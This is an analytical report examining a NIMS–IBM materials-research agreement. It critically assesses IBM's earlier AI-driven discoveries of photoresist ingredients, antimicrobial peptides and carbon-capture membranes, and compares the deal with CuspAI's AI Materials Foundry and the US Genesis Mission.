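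The next big step on IBM's roadmap is Starling, a fault-tolerant computer that IBM expects in 2029. Such a machine builds each logical qubit from many physical qubits so that it can detect and correct errors as it runs. In June 2025, IBM planned for Starling to run 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits, over 10,000 times as many operations as Nighthawk can run. This could make it possible to use phase estimation, which calculates an energy directly and doesn't require the ground state to consist of a few important configurations.

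Merz and colleagues expect early fault-tolerant machines to have 200 to 2,000 logical qubits, enough for 100 to 1,000 orbitals. DMRG has already reached about 100 orbitals, so Starling's advantage, if it has one, would come from materials that DMRG handles poorly. NIMS can start looking for those materials now, using classical computers and the Heron processors already in Japan. That would be a sensible way to carry out the quantum part of the MOU, and useful even if Starling is delayed.

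## What have IBM's earlier materials projects and partnerships produced?

In December 2025, IBM's Seiji Takeda presented three discoveries to the Japanese government's expert council as examples of IBM Material DX. They are two peptides that kill bacteria in the laboratory, a simple molecule that a robot made as a stand-in for a new photoresist ingredient, and some membrane designs that exist only on computers. IBM's partnership with the chemical company JSR has produced published models and a database. IBM and L'Oréal were still building their platform in late 2025.

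| | Photoresist ingredient | Antimicrobial peptides | CO₂ membranes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates generated | 3,000 | About 90,000 | 784 |
| Made in a laboratory | 1 stand-in | 20 | None |
| Worked in laboratory tests | No test reported | 2 | No test reported |
| Time, according to Takeda | About half a year | 48 days | None given |

All three projects predate IBM Material DX, the service they illustrate, which NIMS and IBM date to 2025. IBM's researchers published the work between 2020 and 2022, and Takeda (2021) already used the photoresist and the membranes as examples. None of the projects used FM4M, so they are better evidence of what IBM's researchers can do than of how well the current product works.

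### The photoresist ingredient

To make a chip, a manufacturer coats a silicon wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive film, and projects a pattern onto it. Where light hits the film, an ingredient called a photoacid generator (PAG) releases acid, which changes how easily that part of the film dissolves. Some PAGs may be toxic, persist in the environment and build up in living things. IBM Research says this has drawn regulators' attention and that safer replacements are very hard to bring to market.

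A PAG is a salt, with a positively charged part (the cation) and a negatively charged part (the anion). IBM's team looked for safer cations in five steps, most of which Sanders (2021), in *Accelerated Discovery of Materials for a Sustainable Future*, summarises:

1. Software read about 6,000 patents, papers and other sources and extracted some 5,000 known structures.
2. Few of these had measured properties, so other programs calculated light absorption, toxicity and biodegradability for several hundred.
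3. A generative model trained on the results proposed 3,000 new cations in six hours.
4. Chemists' rules and a model trained with experts cut the list to a few hundred. After simulations, a toxicology expert helped choose the finalists.
5. An AI model planned a synthesis, and IBM's chemistry robot, RoboRXN, carried it out.

To keep the experiment simple, the team had the robot make a related molecule, (4-methylphenyl)dimethylsulfonium triflate, instead of any of the finalists. The synthesis took a single reaction, for which the team cites earlier papers. This shows that the software and the robot could plan and run an easy synthesis, but it is no evidence that any of the 3,000 new designs would work in a photoresist. The team reports no tests of this molecule's toxicity, or of whether it releases acid under light or can pattern a wafer. Sanders listed characterisation and testing among the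 remaining opportunities.

The stand-in would also be an odd choice on environmental grounds. Its anion, triflate, contains a fully fluorinated carbon atom, so it counts as a PFAS ("forever chemical") under the OECD's broad definition. The team had deferred work on the anion.

#### How much time did AI save?

Takeda told the council that IBM found the new PAG in about half a year. He also said that the generative model designed one molecule every seven seconds, which matches 3,000 in six hours, and that this made the first design stage 10 to 100 times faster. But he said that stage normally takes several days, so even an instant result would save only those few days in a six-month project.

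The team also tested whether Bayesian optimisation could reduce the number of simulations. In a library of over 400 candidates, it found the best match for a common type of light used in chip-making after simulating half the library on average, and after 90 candidates in the best case. As described, the test shows no clear gain over picking candidates at random, which would also take half the library on average and would succeed within 90 candidates about one time in five.

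IBM's accounts of the outcome vary. IBM Research describes one new PAG, identified and synthesised in less than a year. On a webinar page, WEinnovators.Club repeats an IBM claim of three new photoresist candidates within a year, compared with the up to ten years and 10–100 million dollars usually needed to discover a new molecule. In its published description, the team reports synthesising only the stand-in. If the ten years include testing and development, IBM is comparing the whole process with only its first stage.

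#### What happened next

IBM kept working on photo-acid generators for at least a short time. In *Sample-Efficient Generation of Novel Photo-acid Generator Molecules using a Deep Generative Model*, Hoffman, Chenthamarakshan and colleagues tried another generative method and had experts judge the molecules it proposed. Their abstract does not mention making any. IBM has since built a tool that screens the products it buys for PFAS and suggests alternatives. Some critical processes still have no workable alternatives, according to IBM Research's *A faster way to screen supply chains for harmful chemicals*.

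Other companies have come closer to a usable material. The Japanese company Central Glass has designed a PFAS-free PAG and used it in patterning a wafer, according to SPIE's *Getting PFAS out of lithography materials* (2025). The American company Qnity won an industry award for a PFAS-free photoresist, according to Buntz's *R&D 100 Winner Spotlight* (2026). These results are more useful benchmarks for IBM's project than the number of molecules a model can generate per minute.

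### Antimicrobial peptides

The peptides are the strongest of the three cases because IBM's researchers and their partners made them and tested them on bacteria. Peptides are short chains of amino acids. Many animals and plants produce peptides that kill bacteria by making holes in their outer membranes. *Accelerating Antimicrobial Discovery with Controllable Deep Generative Models and Molecular Dynamics* (Das, Sercu and colleagues, 2020) describes a search for new peptides that would be short, potent against many kinds of bacteria and safe for the patient.

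Only about 9,000 known peptides were labeled as antimicrobial, but a public database held around 1.7 million peptide sequences. The researchers therefore trained an autoencoder on short peptide sequences of every kind. Like SMI-TED, it compresses each input into a list of numbers, z. They then trained a simple classifier to estimate from z whether a peptide is antimicrobial.

To design a peptide, the program picks a random point z from the regions where real peptides lie and keeps it with a probability equal to the classifier's score, so a point that scores 0.9 is kept nine times out of ten. The decoder then turns the points it receives into sequences. To add a requirement, researchers only need to train another small classifier and multiply its score by the first one's, without retraining the large model.

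The program generated about 90,000 sequences. More accurate classifiers checked them for potency, toxicity and structure, and 163 passed. Das and colleagues then simulated how each one touches a bacterial membrane. In trial runs on known peptides, they had noticed that the number of contacts with the membrane varies less for strong antimicrobials, so they used this variation to choose 20 peptides to make.

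#### Two successes in 20

Two of the 20, YI12 and FK13, worked well. The table shows, in micrograms per millilitre, the lowest concentration that stopped each kind of bacteria from growing and the concentration that burst half of the red blood cells in a rat blood sample.

| | YI12 | FK13 |
|---|---|---|
| *Staphylococcus aureus* | 7.8 | 15.6 |
| *Escherichia coli* | 31.25 | 31.25 |
| *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 125 | 62.5 |
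| Multidrug-resistant *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 31.25 | 15.6 |
| Damage to red blood cells | 125 | 500 |

FK13 has a reasonable safety margin, since it damages blood cells only at 8 to 32 times the doses that stop these bacteria. YI12 has no margin against *Pseudomonas*, because the concentration that stops it also bursts half of the blood cells, although Das and colleagues describe both peptides as biocompatible. In mice, both were much less lethal than polymyxin B, an antibiotic of last resort. *E. coli* did not develop resistance to either peptide over 25 rounds of growth, but began to resist the antibiotic imipenem after six.

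YI12 is unlike any known sequence. FK13 is less novel because its closest match in the training data is a variant of a wheat peptide with similar activity.

The classifier that checked for antimicrobial activity was right about 88 per cent of the time on known peptides, yet 18 of the 20 peptides that passed every filter failed in laboratory tests. Das and colleagues suspect that the generated sequences differed too much from the ones used to test the classifier. NIMS would face the same risk with any model that designs new materials.

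#### Where the comparison goes wrong

Takeda compared IBM's 48 days and 10 per cent success rate with two to four years and under 1 per cent for conventional methods. The IBM figures come from the paper, and the 48 days cover the work from preparing the database to confirming the results in the laboratory.

The baseline is much weaker. The success rate that Das and colleagues say "could be as low as < 1%" is the chance that a new drug reaches the market. IBM counted a peptide as a success if it killed bacteria in a dish and passed early toxicity tests. By the market standard, none of the 20 peptides in the 2020 result succeeded. Takeda does not explain which stages his figure of two to four years covers. That figure does not appear in the paper's main text, where the only conventional timescale is over ten years for a drug to reach the market.

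The 10 per cent is also very uncertain, because with two successes in 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent. Das and colleagues also made 11 peptides that their system predicted would not work, and none did. This control is useful but small. If two working peptides were distributed at random among all 31, both would be in the group of 20 about 41 per cent of the time.

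A fairer test would be for experienced chemists to design 20 peptides by their usual methods and have the same laboratory test them. The paper's closest equivalent is a comparison with one peptide from an earlier study. YI12 and FK13 worked far better than that peptide against *S. aureus* and *E. coli*, though not against *Pseudomonas*. This is good evidence that the method can produce strong candidates, but it gives little indication of how often it does so compared with a chemist.

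Neither peptide was close to being a medicine. Das and colleagues had not yet treated infected animals with them, but listed doing so among their future plans. Takeda's slides from five years later contain the same laboratory result and no mention of treated animals or a clinical trial.

### Membranes for capturing carbon dioxide

A polymer membrane can filter carbon dioxide out of a power station's exhaust if it lets carbon dioxide through more easily than nitrogen. In *AI powered, automated discovery of polymer membranes for carbon capture* (2022), Giro, Hsu and colleagues, including Takeda, designed new polymers for this purpose.

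They started with 1,169 known polymers. Good measurements were scarce, so they calculated three properties of each from its structure, and trained a model to predict them. They then ran the model in reverse to find structures within these ranges:

- a permeability to carbon dioxide of 630 to 4,000 barrer, the usual unit for gas membranes;
- a glass transition temperature of 127 to 327°C, so that the membrane stays rigid in hot gas;
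- a half-decomposition temperature of 277 to 427°C.

A program assembled molecules from atoms, rings and larger fragments to fit these targets, and 784 new candidates remained after screening. Giro and colleagues chose three of them for detailed simulation, including two nearly identical ones to test whether it matters where the units join into a chain. For each polymer, they ran five simulations of carbon dioxide moving through a membrane six nanometres thick. The results agreed with the model's predictions within the margin of error.

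Giro and colleagues call this physical validation, but it compares one calculation with another. The check is useful because the simulation method had usually given the right order of magnitude for known polymers. It cannot show whether a chemist could make the new polymers or form them into a film without defects. The researchers present the method as a way to screen candidates before laboratory tests.

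Takeda's slide describes polymers designed for high permeability, high selectivity, low cost and resistance to heat. The paper's three targets did not include selectivity or cost, and Giro and colleagues name selectivity as something to add later.

Selectivity is essential. Suppose the exhaust is 15 per cent carbon dioxide and 85 per cent nitrogen, and a pump removes whatever gets through the filter. If carbon dioxide passes 20 times as easily as nitrogen, the filtered gas is 78 per cent carbon dioxide. If it passes only five times as easily, the filtered gas is 47 per cent carbon dioxide, and the operator must filter it again. Polymers that let more gas through also tend to be less selective, so searching only for high permeability can lead to the wrong materials. The glass transition target helps somewhat, since rigid polymers are usually more selective than rubbery ones.

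Computing time also limits the method. Giro and colleagues report that each polymer takes about 100 hours from discovery to validation on standard equipment. At that rate, one such machine would need about nine years to check all 784 candidates. A large computer cluster could do it in days, but the laboratory work would still have to be done.

### JSR, L'Oréal and AIST

JSR makes photoresists and other materials for chip factories, so it is well placed to judge whether IBM's tools help. The two companies have done research together for 25 years. Their joint programme of November 2025 includes work on a foundation model and a data platform. They also want to model the many ways of describing a material, a variety that is also a problem in NIMS's own data.

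JSR lists four earlier achievements with the announcement: two models, a new way to describe molecules for machine learning, and PatCID, a database of chemical structures taken from images in patents. These are research tools, and JSR does not name a product that came out of them. The lack of a named product is weak evidence of failure, because a photoresist maker has good reason to keep a successful recipe secret. The announcement also gives no sum of money or end date. Takeda described staff training as part of the partnership, so JSR may value it for more than new materials.

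IBM is building a foundation model for cosmetic formulations, and a platform around it, for L'Oréal. Takeda said 4,000 L'Oréal researchers around the world would use the platform over the next several years in support of the company's sustainability goals, but he gave no results. The project is relevant to NIMS, which runs a joint centre with L'Oréal. Cosmetics are mixtures, so a useful model has to work with ingredients and proportions instead of single molecules. IBM would need a similar ability to work with NIMS's alloys and processing recipes.

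Takeda also said that IBM helped develop a new material for an unnamed Japanese maker of semiconductor equipment, to be used inside its machines. This is the only customer project on his slide that involves a specific material, but outsiders cannot assess it without a name or any data.

The MOU with AIST is the closest match to the NIMS agreement in form, but it concerns quantum computing rather than materials. AIST and IBM said in 2024 that they planned to promote the next generation of quantum computers, develop industrial uses for them, and help Japanese companies become suppliers of parts. These aims are more definite than the list of areas to consider in the NIMS release, since one could count the Japanese companies that sell parts for IBM's machines. However, AIST and IBM set no numerical target, budget or deadline. The MOU shows that IBM was willing to make a broad agreement with a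 Japanese national institute, but it is not evidence of how well IBM does materials research.

### Two other arrangements of 2026

#### CuspAI's AI Materials Foundry

Less than three weeks after the NIMS–IBM announcement, the British startup CuspAI launched a much larger network, the AI Materials Foundry. IO+'s *45 companies are collaborating on an AI network for new materials* (2026) reported the launch on 20 July. CuspAI runs the network through MIRA, an agent that designs materials, predicts their properties, plans how to make them and sends the work to a suitable laboratory. The chip maker NVIDIA provides computing, and Meta provides a model of how atoms interact.

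CuspAI raised 450 million dollars at a valuation of 2.6 billion in a funding round announced with the launch, according to Verdict. The Henry Royce Institute, a British materials centre that joined the network, says the company has raised over 650 million in total. The latest round is several times the roughly 10 billion yen planned for materials in Japan's ARiSE programme.

North American Clean Energy's *CuspAI Launches 'AI Materials Foundry' a Global Network to Accelerate Breakthrough Discoveries* lists all the network's members. Nine of the 31 founding partners are Japanese, including Fujifilm, Mitsui Chemicals and Tokyo Electron. JSR and the American equipment maker Lam Research are also founding partners, although both have recent research agreements with IBM. These companies evidently do not see IBM as their only source of AI for materials. None of the network's 15 laboratories are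 from Japan, which leaves room for NIMS and its autonomous experiments.

CuspAI's data rights could matter most to NIMS and IBM. The company says it has exclusive rights to train AI on two of the main collections of crystal structures, the Cambridge Structural Database and the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, but it does not say how far those rights extend. If they prevent other companies from training commercial models on these collections, IBM will need another source of carefully checked crystal data, and NIMS's AtomWork-Adv is an obvious candidate. NIMS would then have a stronger negotiating position than it had on 1 July.

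CuspAI promises to keep each partner's data in a private system, but it also expects validated results from the network to improve its dataset over time. The launch announcement does not make clear which of the members' results stay private and which feed the shared models. NIMS and IBM would have to clarify this for their own platform too.

CuspAI has as little evidence of success as IBM. In its main example, it searched 300 trillion possible molecules for the Finnish chemical company Kemira and delivered 20 "validated" candidates in six months, a process it says used to take years. Those candidates were still awaiting further testing and validation. As with the peptides, the six months is the time taken to produce a shortlist, and nobody outside the two companies can tell how good it is.

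Most members' commitments are also unclear. CuspAI says members will learn about its methods and how to use MIRA in their own research. It describes only one project as under way, a multi-year partnership with A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency, on semiconductors, carbon capture and electronics. For some of the other members, joining may involve little more than signing an MOU would.

#### The Genesis Mission

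The Genesis Mission is an American government programme to speed up science with AI, built around the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Other agencies have since joined. In August 2026 NIST, the American standards institute, announced that it would carry out two of the Mission's efforts through its AI centres for manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

| | NIMS–IBM | AI Materials Foundry | Genesis Mission |
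|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | Two, with others possible | More than 45 companies, laboratories and data owners | National laboratories, other agencies and companies |
| Data | NIMS's holdings, on terms not announced | Exclusive AI training rights to two crystal databases; licensed journal content | Federal research data |
| Money | No sum announced | 450 million dollars raised in 2026 | About 48 billion yen for all sciences, according to Japan's Cabinet Office |
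| Commitments | To plan projects | One multi-year project described as under way | Government programme; NIST to carry out two efforts |

The NIMS–IBM agreement is the smallest and least definite of the three, but NIMS does not have to choose between them. If its planned work with American national laboratories goes ahead, NIMS could compare IBM's tools with American public ones on its own machines and count how many of the materials each system proposes work when made.
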